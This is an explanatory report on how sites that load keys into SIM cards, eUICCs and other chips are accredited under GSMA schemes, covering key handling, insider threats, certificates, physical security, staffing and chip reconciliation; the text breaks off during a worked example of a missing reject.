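# Security accreditation of the sites that put keys into SIMs, smart cards and AI chips

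## What happens at a site that puts keys into chips

SIM cards and bank cards come off the production line identical. Before a card can be used, somebody has to write data into it that distinguishes it from the others: an identifier, one or more secret keys and, in newer designs, a certificate. The industry calls this step personalization, and a personalization site generates this data, writes it into chips, or does both.

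A site that puts keys into chips usually works for another company. A mobile operator orders a batch of SIM cards, a card maker personalizes them, and the operator then relies on those cards for years. The best-known audit scheme for this trade belongs to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. It covers sites that personalize UICCs, the smart cards that run the SIM application. (Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, also offers certificates for sites.) The GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023) divides the life of a SIM into seven phases, from software development to disposal. Auditors look at two in the middle, data generation and personalization.

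### One SIM, from order to delivery

An operator and a card maker who have never worked together share no secret, so they begin by making one. The GSMA's *Security Guidelines for Exchange of UICC Credentials* (2020) describe how. Several employees, the key custodians, each generate one share of a "zone master key". Each share is as long as the key itself. A custodian seals the share in a tamper-evident bag and sends it to a counterpart at the other company, and the next share leaves only once the first has arrived unopened, preferably by a different means of transport. At each end a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them without revealing them, combines the shares. One of the two suggested methods is a bitwise XOR:

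*K* = *s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *s*ₙ

Someone who has stolen every share but one still knows nothing about *K*, because the missing share could turn the result into any value. The two companies compare a short check value computed from *K* to confirm they hold the same key, then destroy the shares. From then on, they use the zone master key to encrypt the other keys they send each other.

Now the operator can place an order. It sends an input file with the data for the batch, such as the IMSI of each card (the number by which a network recognizes a subscription). The site's data-generation system turns the file into one record per card. The most sensitive item in the record is the subscriber key, which engineers write as Ki. Sometimes the operator supplies the keys itself. Otherwise the site draws each Ki at random, or both companies derive it from a master key:

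Ki = *f*(master key, input unique to the card)

With derivation, nobody has to ship the individual keys. However, a thief who gets the master key and the inputs can compute the Ki of every card in the batch.

A personalization machine then loads each record into a card's non-volatile memory and prints the card. Some cards fail, and the site has to make sure it destroys them, because it may load the same record into the replacement. If the rejected card survives, both cards carry the same identity. This is one reason sites practise reconciliation, checking that the good, rejected and unused chips leaving a process add up to the number that entered it.

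The last step, returning card data to the operator, matters most for security. A card is useless unless the operator also knows its Ki. When a phone connects, the network sends the card a random number. The card computes an answer from that number and its Ki, the operator's authentication centre does the same calculation, and the network compares the results. So unless the operator already has the keys, the site has to send back an output file that pairs every card's identifier with its Ki. The GSMA recommends three layers of protection for such files. The sender encrypts each key individually under a transport key, which keeps the keys secret even if someone steals the file. It then encrypts the whole file again with an integrity check and sends it over a secure protocol.

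By the time the cards are in the shops, the same Ki has existed in the card, in the site's production systems, in a file in transit and in the operator's authentication centre. Backups may hold more copies. The GSMA advises card makers to keep the data for no more than seven months after sending out the files and cards, and then to erase it securely, including from backups.

### The dishonest insider

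In *Provably Secure Chipcard Personalization or How To Fool Malicious Insiders* (2002), Handschuh, Naccache and colleagues, who worked at the card manufacturer Gemplus, examined what someone inside such a site could do. They listed what an operator would want at the end of personalization: the card should contain a proper key, the operator should know the correct key for each card, and nobody else should know it.

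They concluded that the usual procedure secures only the first of these if a dishonest person controls the personalization computer. That person can send the operator a wrong key, in which case the card won't work and someone will eventually complain. They can also send the right key and keep a copy, in which case both the card and a clone made with the copied key will work.

The obvious repair is to let the card choose its own Ki, encrypt it under the operator's public key and output the result. It fails. The insider gives the card a public key of their own, decrypts what comes out, notes the Ki, encrypts it again under the operator's real key and passes it on. Nobody notices. Handschuh and colleagues therefore made the subscriber key depend on the public key that the card had received. The card picks a random number *r*, stores

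Ki = *H*(*r*, PK)

where *H* is a hash function and PK the operator's public key, and outputs only *r*, encrypted under PK. The operator decrypts *r* and computes the same hash. An insider who swaps in a false key PK′ can still learn what the card has stored, but the card now holds *H*(*r*, PK′) while the operator computes *H*(*r*, PK). The two differ, and the network rejects the card. An insider can spoil cards this way but cannot clone one that works.

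The proof relies on the card being tamper-resistant, and the Gemplus researchers set aside the case in which the manufacturer's whole staff conspires against the operator. The industry did not adopt the method as a general rule. The GSMA's 2020 guidelines still describe subscriber keys that operators and card makers generate or derive outside the card, preferably in an HSM.

Any kind of chip can either have its key injected or generate the key itself. In injection, equipment outside the chip makes the key and writes it in, so a copy exists outside for at least a moment and the site has to protect and erase it. If the chip generates the key, the secret never leaves the chip, and the buyer has to trust the chip's random number generator and software instead.

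### One eUICC

An eUICC, the chip behind eSIM, is a UICC whose operator profiles can be changed remotely. A profile is the bundle of identifiers, keys and applications that a site used to write permanently into a SIM. The owner of a phone with an eUICC downloads the profile from a server instead. The server has had no previous contact with the chip, so before sending the operator's secrets it must verify that the recipient is a genuine tamper-resistant chip and not a program on a laptop.

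It would be impractical for every chip to share a secret with every server in advance, so eSIM uses key pairs. The chip signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A chain of certificates shows that this public key belongs to a real eUICC. Each certificate names the holder of a public key and carries the signature of the party one step up the chain.

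At the top is a root certificate. The GSMA has selected outside companies to act as root certificate issuers on its behalf. One level down is the EUM certificate, named after the eUICC manufacturer that holds it, and below that come the certificates of the individual chips. (The rules for consumer devices also allow intermediate certificates between these levels.)

Under the GSMA's certificate policy (2026), a manufacturer joins the certificate chain by generating its own key pair and sending the issuer a signing request that contains the public key. It signs the request with the private key to prove that it has that key without disclosing it. The issuer checks that the company exists, that it does business at the address it gives and that the people who filed the request may act for it. The manufacturer must also have shown that it complies with the eSIM specifications, and the GSMA must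 approve before the issuer signs.

Manufacturers generate a key of this importance in a key ceremony, a scripted, recorded session in which several authorized people generate or load a key. The ceremony runs under dual control, which means that no single person can complete a sensitive action. The GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme* (2023), the consolidated requirements that auditors apply, also sets out the principle that no one person ever knows a whole key. The EUM's private key then goes into an HSM in the production environment, because the factory needs it all day.

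For each chip, the site generates a key pair, puts the public key and the chip's identifier into a certificate, and signs the certificate with the EUM key. It then writes the private key and the certificates into the chip. A download server can later check the chip's certificate against the EUM certificate, and the EUM certificate against the root. The server also has the chip sign a fresh random number, which shows that the chip has the private key.

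In the GSMA's life cycle for eUICCs, the site generates the chip's key pair during data generation, before personalization starts. A site that follows this order holds the private key in its own systems before injecting it into the chip, although in principle the key need not exist anywhere outside the chip. The GSMA's certificate policy forbids certificates for a shared private key, but nobody can tell from a certificate whether the site kept a copy.

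Some eUICCs, called integrated eUICCs, are built into a larger system-on-chip, and their makers may not want to do all the sensitive work in one place. The GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP) Scope Definitions* (2023) describe a two-step process for such cases. First, an accredited site writes hardware security credentials into the device. Later, perhaps in another company's factory, the device uses those credentials to authenticate itself, and an accredited site remotely turns it into a working UICC.

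The private key of an eUICC is a device identity key, a private key unique to one chip that the chip uses to prove which device it is. Other chips, including AI accelerators, carry such keys too. Some also use them for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and the recipient checks it against the manufacturer's certificates. Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret, because anyone with a copy can sign any statement on any computer.

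### What a thief gains

A thief who obtains a readable output file has the Ki of every card in the batch, which is enough to clone the cards and compute the keys that encrypt their traffic. No design of this type can avoid this exposure entirely, because the operator and the card must both have the secret and somebody has to carry it from one to the other.

With key pairs, only public keys and certificates need to travel, and these are useless to a thief, but the private key of even one chip is worth stealing. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* reports that researchers took the key and certificate from one eUICC by the supplier Kigen and used them to download profiles of AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and other operators in clear text. Profiles contain the operators' secret keys, so eSIM still uses shared secrets. They now reach the chip by download, and the chip's key pair protects them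 on the way.

The EUM's signing key is the most valuable target. Anyone who holds it, or can get the HSM to sign on request, can invent a chip, give it an identifier and a fresh key pair, and issue a certificate that every server will accept, all without touching a real chip. Because there are so many chips, the GSMA does not have their certificates revoked one by one. If an eUICC is compromised, the issuer may instead revoke the EUM certificate used to sign the chip's certificate. Servers that respect the revocation will then also reject every genuine chip whose certificate came from the same EUM key. The GSMA requires a manufacturer that uses one EUM key at several sites to be able to trace each chip to the site that generated its data. Otherwise, the manufacturer could not tell which chips a break-in at one site had put in doubt.

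### What the buyer cannot see

An operator that receives a batch of cards can check some of the site's work. It can put a card into a phone to see whether the network accepts it, and it can verify an eUICC's certificates up to the root. A chip whose key someone copied at the factory passes both tests, because copying a key does not change the chip. The operator can also search the batch for identifiers or public keys that occur twice, but this does not catch a duplicate that someone smuggled out of the site. The operator may notice a conflict if that duplicate connects to the network, but a thief who uses the copied key only to eavesdrop will not cause one.

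According to the GSMA, operators depend on their suppliers to control these risks. Not all of the risks involve malice. The threats that the GSMA lists for production include duplicates caused by software bugs, undestroyed rejects or reused data. They also include the loss, disclosure or alteration of sensitive data, and products getting mixed up on the line. Inspecting a finished chip reveals little of this, so accreditation auditors visit the site where the chip got its keys. They judge whether the site's procedures would prevent a copy or a duplicate, and whether its records show that staff follow those procedures.

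The scheme is voluntary for conventional SIMs, though the GSMA advises operators to buy only from accredited suppliers. Accreditation is mandatory for eUICCs, perhaps because an operator that sends a profile to an eUICC is trusting a manufacturer that somebody else chose. An operator that buys SIM cards can choose its card maker and question it.

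## Deciding which certificate a site needs

Mobile operators ask their SIM suppliers for SAS-UP, the GSMA's accreditation for UICC production. Visa and Mastercard require the factories that make their bank cards to meet the payment industry's own rules. A company that personalizes both kinds of card in one building therefore goes through two audits, even though the auditors look at much the same doors, safes and HSMs.

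The simplest way to decide is to start with what the site does, which rules out most schemes, and then ask each customer which certificate it accepts. A company's industry is a poor guide, because some chip-testing firms need the same accreditation as a SIM card factory, while some chip factories are not eligible for it.

### Five schemes compared

| Scheme | Owner | What it protects | Phases covered | Voluntary? |
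|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS-UP | GSMA | Subscriber keys, eUICC keys and certificates, personalized chips | Data generation, personalization and later packaging; for eUICCs also the EUM key and certificate | Yes for conventional SIMs; a condition for an EUM certificate |
| SAS-SM | GSMA | Operator profiles and keys on the servers that deliver them | Remote management, after the chip has left the factory | Yes in name; a condition for a server's certificate |
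| Common Criteria site certification | National certification bodies | Designs, keys and products that the site names as its assets | Any development or production phase the site puts forward | Yes; without it, evaluators examine the site for each product |
| PCI Card Production | PCI Security Standards Council | Cardholder data, PINs, issuers' keys, blank and finished cards | Card manufacture, data preparation, personalization, storage and dispatch | No, for vendors whom a payment brand obliges to comply |
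| Trusted supplier accreditation | Defense Microelectronics Activity, part of the US Defense Department | Integrity of chips and confidentiality of their designs | Design, mask making, wafer manufacture, packaging and test | Yes for the supplier; a condition for some defence orders |

A site needs SAS-SM if it runs the servers that send profiles to eUICCs already in use. The certificate lists several services separately. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Kigen UK Limited Dublin Ireland 0627* (2026) covers preparing profiles, data centre operations and a remote manager for connected devices such as meters, but not the discovery service, which phones use to check for waiting profiles. The GSMA adds in a note that Kigen had run the remote manager live, but not yet with GSMA-certified products. A customer who wants the remote manager should read the note as well as the scope.

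Some companies need only one item on the list. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained SAS-SM certification for data centre operations and management in its Paris and Ohio regions. A company that rents space there can run its profile server in an accredited data centre, but it still needs accreditation for its own service.

Both GSMA schemes take their security requirements from the same catalogue, so a company that wants both certificates can do much of the preparation once.

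A council founded by the large payment card brands publishes the PCI requirements, with one set for physical security and another for logical security, meaning keys, data and networks. Each brand decides which vendors must comply and what happens to those that don't. The scheme covers earlier stages of manufacturing than SAS-UP does, because a blank card with a bank's design and a hologram is worth stealing even before it holds any data, whereas a blank SIM is worth much less.

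The Defense Department's accreditation is meant to prevent someone from altering a chip, or stealing its design, before the chip goes into a weapon or a secure radio. It therefore covers the design and manufacturing steps that SAS-UP leaves out. A 2012 Department instruction required its programmes to buy custom-made chips for certain sensitive systems from accredited suppliers, but did not extend that rule to ordinary commercial chips. Customers of a site that only personalizes commercial products would rarely ask for this accreditation, and it does not replace an audit of how the site handles millions of individual keys.

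Common Criteria site certification suits companies that work on many evaluated products. The evaluators of a smart-card chip also have to examine the sites where it is designed and made, and a site certificate lets them reuse an earlier examination. Each site proposes the scope of its certificate in a document called a Site Security Target. Scopes can differ a great deal, so a buyer has to read them before comparing certificates.

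### Where SAS-UP begins and ends

SAS-UP does not cover the first three phases of the GSMA's life cycle for a conventional SIM: software development (writing the operating system and applications), chip design, and production (manufacturing, assembling and testing the device that a site will later personalize). Its coverage starts with data generation and continues through personalization, which includes packaging, delivery, reworking defective cards and destroying rejects. It ends when the operator takes responsibility for the cards.

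For an eUICC, the GSMA adds two phases, certificate generation and integration. SAS-UP covers certificate generation, in which the manufacturer obtains its EUM certificate before data generation starts, but not integration, in which a device maker builds the finished chip into a phone or a car. Remote management of the chip is covered by SAS-SM instead of SAS-UP.

An accredited site may therefore load perfectly protected keys into a chip whose operating system leaks them. The site also depends on secrets from a phase that its audit does not cover. Delivery keys guard blank chips on their way to personalization, and the GSMA places the initialization of these keys in the chip design phase. If someone copied them at the chip designer's premises, a SAS-UP audit of the personalization site would not detect it.

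The GSMA covers the earlier phases of an eUICC separately, through a security evaluation of the product. GSMA's *RSP Compliance Process* (2025), which sets the rules for eSIM products in consumer devices, also requires manufacturers to have both the hardware and the eUICC functions evaluated. According to Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme* (2025), products certified under the GSMA's own evaluation scheme meet a level that includes ALC_DVS.2, the Common Criteria requirement that development and production security measures be shown to be sufficient, not only present. An eUICC maker may therefore face two kinds of site audit, SAS-UP where the keys are loaded and Common Criteria where the product is developed.

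SAS-UP accepts only sites that do work within its scope. A factory that makes identical blank chips and ships them elsewhere is not eligible, however good its security, but it becomes eligible if it starts writing individual data into the chips. In wafer-level personalization, equipment loads this data while the chips are still together on the silicon wafer, and the GSMA notes that this is normally part of wafer testing. A testing firm that does this handles the same secrets as a card factory. The packaging firm that later cuts up the wafer may also need accreditation, because it separates good chips from bad ones and has to account for them.

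The steps that the scheme covers have changed several times. In 2013 the GSMA removed embedding, the step that puts a chip into its card. It removed the printing of PIN letters in 2014 and added the production of integrated eUICCs in 2019. An older certificate may therefore not cover the same steps as a new one. Each certificate shows which version of the standard the auditors applied.

### When one site depends on another

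Personalization often takes place at more than one site. A company may generate the data in one country, write it into chips in another and run the computer network for both sites from a third. The GSMA gives the SAS-UP certificate to a primary site and records the places that do part of its work as supporting sites.

According to GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Thales DIS India Private Ltd. Noida India 0127* (2025), Thales, a large French SIM maker, generates data for UICCs and eUICCs at Noida but personalizes nothing there. The GSMA lists a Thales site at Gémenos in France as a supporting site for central IT and firewall management. It makes sense to audit this work because whoever controls the firewall could open a way into the data-generation systems without visiting Noida.

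Each supporting site has its own expiry date, which can come before the primary site's. Noida's certificate runs to January 2027, but the entry for Gémenos ran only to February 2026. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Thales DIS Shanghai Co. Ltd. Shanghai China 0626* (2024) was valid until the end of June 2026, on condition that the supporting site stayed certified, and that site's certification then ran to the end of February. If Thales had let it lapse, Shanghai's certificate would have failed its condition four months before its printed expiry date, even if nothing at Shanghai had changed.

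The supporting site may also belong to another company. Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE) packages and tests chips for many customers, and GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate ASE Inc. Kaohsiung Taiwan 0326* (2024) depends on the certificate of the chip maker NXP in Hamburg. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd. Taichung Taiwan 1026* (2024) depends in the same way on Qualcomm's certificate in San Diego. Neither document says when the other company's certificate expires, so the reader has to look it up. Siliconware's certificate runs to October 2026, but in April 2024 the GSMA's public list, *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)*, showed Qualcomm's San Diego certificate expiring in June 2025. Qualcomm therefore had to renew its certificate for Siliconware's to stay valid for its full term.

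A site that relies on a partner in this way should find out when the partner's next audit is due. Their contract should require the partner to warn the site if it expects to fail the audit or close its own site. A buyer has to check every site named on the certificate, not only the one that ships the chips.

### How a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

The GSMA has no legal power over card makers, so for conventional SIMs it has to persuade them, mainly by pointing to savings. *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS)* (2019) tells suppliers that accreditation leads to fewer inspections by individual operators, and tells operators that they can rely on the audits at no cost. An operator can still choose a cheaper, unaccredited supplier.

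eUICCs gave the GSMA a stronger lever, because they depend on certificates under its root. The GSMA makes compliance with its rules a condition for the certificates, and SAS-UP accreditation of the production site is one of those rules. GSMA staff confirmed this to Security Explorations in June 2025: a manufacturer must have SAS-UP before it can obtain an EUM certificate. The same applies to SAS-SM and the companies that run profile servers. A manufacturer without an EUM certificate can still build working eUICCs, but only for customers whose servers trust some other root.

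The rule creates a problem for newcomers. Auditors want to see how a site handles its EUM key and certificate, and the site cannot have a GSMA certificate until it has passed the audit. The GSMA solves this with two statuses:

- **GSMA PKI Ready** means that the site has suitable controls and that the auditors checked them with certificates from outside the GSMA's system. These may be test certificates, in which case the auditors watch a dry run, or certificates from another issuer that the site uses in live production.
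- **GSMA PKI Live** means that the site has shown the same controls at work with GSMA certificates in use.

A new manufacturer therefore goes through the first audit with test certificates and becomes PKI Ready. It also has its product tested and its security evaluated, and then declares compliance to the GSMA, which aims to confirm a valid declaration within two working days. It can ask an issuer for the EUM certificate only after these steps. Once it has used that certificate in production, a later audit can make the site PKI Live, which is the status Noida has.

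Both statuses refer only to the manufacturer's own key pair and certificate. Issuing certificates to individual chips counts as data generation, and a site needs "eUICC" in that part of its scope before the GSMA's system will accept the chip certificates it produces. A buyer should look for both this entry and PKI Live, because PKI Live alone shows that a site looks after the signing key properly but doesn't show that it may use the key to make eUICCs.

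The GSMA offers a similar route to certification for sites that have no orders yet. To get provisional certification, a site must show that all its systems, processes and controls are in place, even though it has no live production. It receives full certification after auditors have seen live production and found it satisfactory. A provisional certificate is weaker evidence than a full one because staff have not yet had to follow the procedures while meeting delivery deadlines.

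A certificate can be refused only before it is issued, and an EUM certificate lasts for years. GSMA staff told Security Explorations that they had matched its validity to the life of the devices. The certificate can therefore outlast the site accreditation it depended on, so the GSMA requires manufacturers to maintain SAS-UP accreditation for as long as they make the product, and to notify it when they add or drop a production site. The GSMA also treats each manufacturer as a certificate authority and requires continued conformance to stay in the system.

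If a manufacturer ignored these duties, the strongest sanction would be to revoke its EUM certificate. That would also cut off genuine chips, so the GSMA seems unlikely to do it over an overdue audit alone. The manufacturer's need for future certificates and orders probably does more than the threat of revocation to keep it in the scheme.

Another exception covers field-test eUICCs, which are chips whose maker has not yet completed functional or security certification. They can receive certificates without a compliance declaration to the GSMA, but separate rules govern their use.

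### How many sites are accredited, and where

On 29 April 2024 the GSMA listed 67 sites under SAS-UP, in 27 countries or territories. China had 17, Taiwan six, France five, and Germany, India and South Korea four each. The United States had two, run by Qualcomm and Thales. The list also included sites in Algeria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, which suggests that operators in smaller markets can often find an accredited supplier nearby.

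Far fewer sites were accredited to produce the data for eUICCs. Twenty-five had full accreditation and four had provisional accreditation, not counting sites that take part only in the two-step process for integrated eUICCs. Under SAS-SM, the GSMA listed four cloud suppliers and 37 sites of companies that manage subscriptions.

These figures describe the scheme as it stood then. No SAS-UP certificate on that list ran beyond March 2026, so a site on it is accredited today only if it has renewed. Even in April 2024, the list included two sites, in South Africa and South Korea, with certificates dated to the end of March, and 17 entries that the GSMA had marked as resting on a remote audit or a temporary extension.

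The GSMA does not publish a list of the companies that hold EUM certificates. When Security Explorations asked for their names, number or at least countries, GSMA staff referred it to the list of accredited sites. An operator that receives an eUICC from an unfamiliar manufacturer can use that list to find the site that generated the chip's keys, check that the site's scope includes eUICC data, then check the dates of the supporting sites on its certificate.

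## Securing the building, the staff and the count of chips

A site that applies for SAS-UP works from FS.18, the GSMA's catalogue of security requirements. Version 9.1 (February 2023) covers management, information, staff and the building in its first five chapters, and the chips on the production line in chapter 9.

Auditors have used editions later than version 9.1. They used version 10.0 at the card maker Idemia's site in Flintbek, Germany, according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) UICC Production (UP)* (2025), and version 11.1 at Valid's subscription management site in Coslada, near Madrid, according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) Subscription Management (SM)* (2026). The GSMA raises the first number of the version when it makes changes that materially affect how a site implements its controls. It may do so only on 1 April and 1 October, and auditors start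 applying the new edition six months later. The GSMA has made at least two such sets of changes since version 9.1, so before buying equipment, a site should check the current edition for figures such as how long it must keep camera recordings.

### Requirements that leave the method open

For most subjects, FS.18 sets an objective in one column and describes a way to reach it in the next. For example, a site must be able to monitor what people do in its secure areas, and the guideline beside this requirement suggests cameras. The GSMA calls its requirements "in general, non-prescriptive". A site may use other means if they achieve the same objective to an acceptable level.

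Because the scheme doesn't fix every detail, one catalogue can serve very different sites without constant exceptions. A plant that tests wafers can't use the counting machines of a card factory, and national laws differ on what an employer may ask a job applicant.

However, it makes audit results harder to predict. Auditors consider whether a control is part of the site's normal work, whether it suits the site's risks, whether staff can keep it up, and whether records show that it has worked. They also compare it with what they have accepted at similar sites, which an applicant can't see. Even a site that follows the guidelines can fail for lack of evidence, and the GSMA strongly recommends having four to six weeks of continuous operation on record before the audit. Buyers also can't tell from two sites' certificates whether one site chose stronger controls than the other.

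A new applicant would do well to treat the guidelines as the default and write down its reasons for any departure. It can also ask in advance, which the GSMA encourages for sites that plan to handle blank and personalized chips in the same room, where the two are harder to keep apart.

### Zones, doors and cameras

The protection a chip needs depends on what it contains. The GSMA puts finished, half-finished and rejected UICCs in Class 1, along with secret keys. Blank chips waiting for personalization are in Class 2. They contain no subscriber's secrets, but a thief could turn one into a duplicate, so the site still has to account for them. Plastic sheets and other generic materials fall below both classes and need only ordinary stock control.

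Every site must have a security plan that marks its boundary, defines one or more levels of secure area inside it, and sets a standard of protection for each level. The boundary is where protection begins and need not be a fence. The plan also shows which of these areas each step in the life of a sensitive asset takes place in. The GSMA expects the asset to stay inside a high security area throughout, so a bin of rejected cards in a corridor would break this rule.

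Auditors can test the plan by following one order through the building, from the arrival of the blank chips to the loading bay. The site must disclose every area where it may create, store or process sensitive assets, and the GSMA lets auditors ask for proof that the site does not use its other rooms for this.

The building must resist an attack for "an appropriate period". The guideline ties this period to the time that guards or police need to respond:

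time to break in > time until the alarm + time until help arrives

The GSMA asks for sensors that detect an attack while it is under way, so that guards can arrive before the burglar gets in. Suppose guards need six minutes to reach a storeroom whose wall withstands tools for eight. If a vibration sensor triggers within the first minute, they arrive with at least a minute to spare. If the only sensor detects movement inside the room, it triggers after the burglar is through the wall, and the burglar then has six minutes alone with the chips. The GSMA also draws attention to emergency exits, where a burglar may be able to open a strong door by cutting its hinges.

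Most of the people who could steal a chip are allowed in the building. Access to each secure area must follow a "need to be there" rule. The guideline suggests barriers that admit one person at a time, with anti-passback, which refuses a card already listed as inside so that an employee can't hand it back to let a colleague in. It suggests requiring a card plus a PIN, or the presence of two people, for vaults, server rooms, data processing rooms and key ceremony rooms. An auditor can ask an employee to use the same card twice in a row, then check the log for the refusal and for signs that somebody reviewed it.

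Anyone who can change access rights in such a system can let themselves in anywhere, and so can anyone who borrows a powerful card meant for emergencies. The GSMA wants specific controls against both risks, and wants every change of rights to be traceable to the person who made it. Mechanical keys need a catalogue and a record of who has them.

Deliveries and fire alarms both force a site to open its doors. For deliveries, the guideline is a buffer zone between the loading bay and the secure area, so that drivers and production staff never meet. In an evacuation, people's safety comes first, but somebody has to check that the secure areas are empty and watch the exits so that nobody slips back in. The site must account for all its assets before work restarts.

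An alarm system should keep its own log, and staff should record a reason for every alarm. The GSMA suggests that sites consider alarms that arm themselves whenever a sensitive room is empty, because people forget to set them.

Sites should keep camera recordings for at least 90 days, or for as long as the law allows if that is less. Cameras that follow people or sealed boxes should record more than three frames a second, and cameras that show someone handling individual chips should record more than six. If a site keeps recordings only for the minimum period, auditors can't use them to verify last year's destruction of rejects.

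The guards in the control room should have a reference picture for each fixed camera so they can notice if somebody has turned it. Auditors expect the guards to show basic competence with the alarm, access and camera systems during the audit. A simple test is to pick an entry from a production log and ask a guard to find the matching recording.

### Hiring, training and leaving

The personnel chapter follows an employee from application to departure. Auditors work through it mainly by comparing one list with another.

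| Control | Requirement | What the guideline suggests | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A policy for applicants and employees, as far as local law allows | An interview and checks of education and past jobs; where legal, criminal record and credit checks | Take names from the access system and ask who checked what, and when |
| Re-screening | Part of the same policy | Repeat the criminal record and credit checks regularly, for example every one or two years, where legal | Look for overdue checks among long-serving staff |
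| Training | Adequate security training on an ongoing basis | At the start and then regularly, for example once a year; special training for high security areas; access only for people whose training is current | Compare the training records with the list of people who can enter |
| Incident reporting | Procedures for reporting breaches and for disciplining staff | A way to report confidentially, and follow-up of each report | Ask a machine operator how to report a colleague |
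| Departure | An exit procedure for every employee | A checklist, return of property, removal of all access, an escort where appropriate | Compare leaving dates with the dates on which cards and accounts stopped working |

Employees also sign a confidentiality agreement, which should still bind them after they leave, for as long as the information remains confidential. Temporary staff, contractors and visitors should sign one too.

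Staff screening is probably the control that varies most between countries. Two sites can hold the same certificate even though one has seen its employees' criminal records and the other isn't allowed to ask for them. Screening is also a weak defence against someone who was honest when hired and later runs into debt or accepts a bribe. Repeated credit checks may catch the debt, but to guard against bribery a site has to rely on dual control, which forces an outsider to corrupt two people instead of one.

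### Who is in charge, and who checks

A site must appoint a security manager. The job need not be full-time, but the site has to show that the manager has enough time for it. A group from several departments, including senior managers, should meet at least once a quarter to deal with security problems, and auditors will want evidence of the meetings. Every sensitive asset should have an identifiable owner at all times, including while it is stored between production steps.

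The site must assess its security risks periodically and base its security strategy on the results. The GSMA recommends keeping this assessment separate from the one for business continuity, because fire and theft threaten different things. The site also needs a plan for continuing production after a disaster. It should rehearse the plan about once a year, typically in a desk exercise where team members play their own roles. SAS-UP doesn't require a backup site, though a customer's contract may.

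If a contractor does part of the accredited work, the contract must give the site the right to audit the contractor and to require it to take part in the SAS audit. If the contractor refuses, the site may lose its certification. The rule is stricter for eUICCs. Until a chip can accept an operator's profile, a site may send it only to production sites with SAS-UP accreditation.

The auditors visit for a few days. GSMA's certificate for Valid makes the site responsible for staying compliant for the rest of the certification period, including after it makes changes. To do so, the site must audit itself. The GSMA describes three levels of checking. Staff or supervisors check their own area as part of daily work, for instance by signing off a count. Auditors from outside that area then check that those records are complete and independently test whether the controls work. Somebody also periodically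 reviews whether the programme still covers everything.

The site should plan these audits around what needs checking, even if that means finding more auditors. Production audits should cover different shifts and products, because a night shift with fewer people may let one person do a job that requires two. The GSMA also warns against rigid checklists, which can keep auditors from noticing a new problem. An outside auditor can compare the schedule with the completed reports, then repeat one of the checks to see if the result is the same.

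### Counting chips in and out

These controls make it harder to take a chip, and reconciliation is meant to reveal when somebody has taken one anyway. The GSMA requires end-to-end reconciliation for all Class 1 assets.

Take an invented batch as an illustration. A site issues 10,000 blank chips to personalization. At the end it has 9,930 good cards, 52 rejects and 18 unused blanks:

9,930 + 52 + 18 = 10,000

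The batch balances. Before it can rely on this result, the site has to know that each of the four numbers is right.

A site must count the chips entering personalization under dual control, which the GSMA also calls the four-eyes principle. Either two people each count the whole batch, or one counts while the other watches. Some uncertainty is unavoidable earlier in the process, because chip modules arrive on long reels and a site may start from the manufacturer's figure for the good modules on each reel. Sites can count card bodies exactly, and the GSMA expects them to do that at every stage.

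The records should show how many chips were good, rejected or left over after each step, and who was responsible for them. Whenever a batch changes hands, both parties count it. At the end, an independent person reviews the records and reconciles the batch. The GSMA strongly recommends reconciling between steps as well. If a site counts only at the beginning and the end, a missing chip could have disappeared at any point in between.

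Staff count the good cards a final time as they pack them, and should then immediately seal the box with a tamper-evident seal. A camera, ideally mounted overhead, should keep both steps in continuous view. From then on the site counts boxes instead of cards. If the cards go into envelopes, the site should first confirm that each envelope contains one. Sealed boxes may stay in the production or dispatch area for up to 48 hours if a camera covers them, after which staff should move them to a separate locked area.

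Counting machines can be fooled because a typical card counter detects the edges of cards in a stack but cannot identify the cards. If bank cards or blank card bodies are kept in the same room, someone can steal a SIM and put one of them in its place. A card whose removable SIM is missing will also pass, because its edge is still there. Sites should therefore control everything that enters the production area, keep batches in locked trolleys or sealed boxes, and check that each card is complete.

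An auditor can choose a finished batch, add up the numbers from the original records, and look for the recordings of the first and last counts. The site should have logged the time of each count and the names of the people who made it.

### Remaking a spoiled card

Some of the 52 rejects may have failed after a machine loaded their data, perhaps because the printing was crooked. When the site loads the same data into new chips, which the GSMA calls re-personalization, it must keep the rejected cards from working as duplicates.

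Two people must authorize each remake. The site should disable the rejected card electronically, under the control of two people, and mark it as a reject. Under version 9.1, this has to happen before the remake starts, but the site can physically destroy the card later. The site may therefore have the rejected card in a locked bin and its live replacement in a box for hours or days, and it relies on the disabling having worked. If a card no longer responds to a reader, the site can't disable it electronically, so only the mark and the locked bin protect it until the site destroys it.

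The production log offers another check on the invented batch. Suppose the order was for 9,930 cards, all 52 rejects had already received data, and the site remade every one. The machines then loaded data 9,982 times, using 9,930 different records. The 52 repeated loads should match 52 authorizations and 52 disabled cards. A fifty-third repeat would mean that somebody had used a record again without permission, even if the chips still added up. (The data systems should have their own checks against this.)

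### Destroying the rejects

The GSMA recommends destroying rejects often, for example daily or weekly, so that they don't pile up. Rejected cards and modules should never leave the site intact.

Two employees from different parts of the business should destroy the rejected cards, and the site should vary the pairs wherever it can. Just before destruction, they compare the rejects with the records. They may count the cards one by one, or check the seals on packs that two people counted and sealed earlier. Both then watch every card go into the shredder, or they can load the cards into a feeder that neither can open alone and leave the machine to run. Afterwards they look inside the machine to make sure nothing is stuck.

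The shredder should cut the chip's active area to half its original size in at least one dimension, typically 3 to 4 mm for the larger SIM formats and 2 to 3 mm for the smallest. Chips meant for soldering into a device are even smaller and need special equipment. An ordinary office shredder could leave the chip whole inside a strip of plastic.

A camera should cover the rejects continuously from the count to the shredder, which is easiest if counting and shredding happen in the same room. An auditor can ask to see the shredder's output, then compare the destruction log with the recordings.

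### One chip short

Now suppose that the two employees find 51 rejects in the bin:

9,930 + 51 + 18 = 9,999

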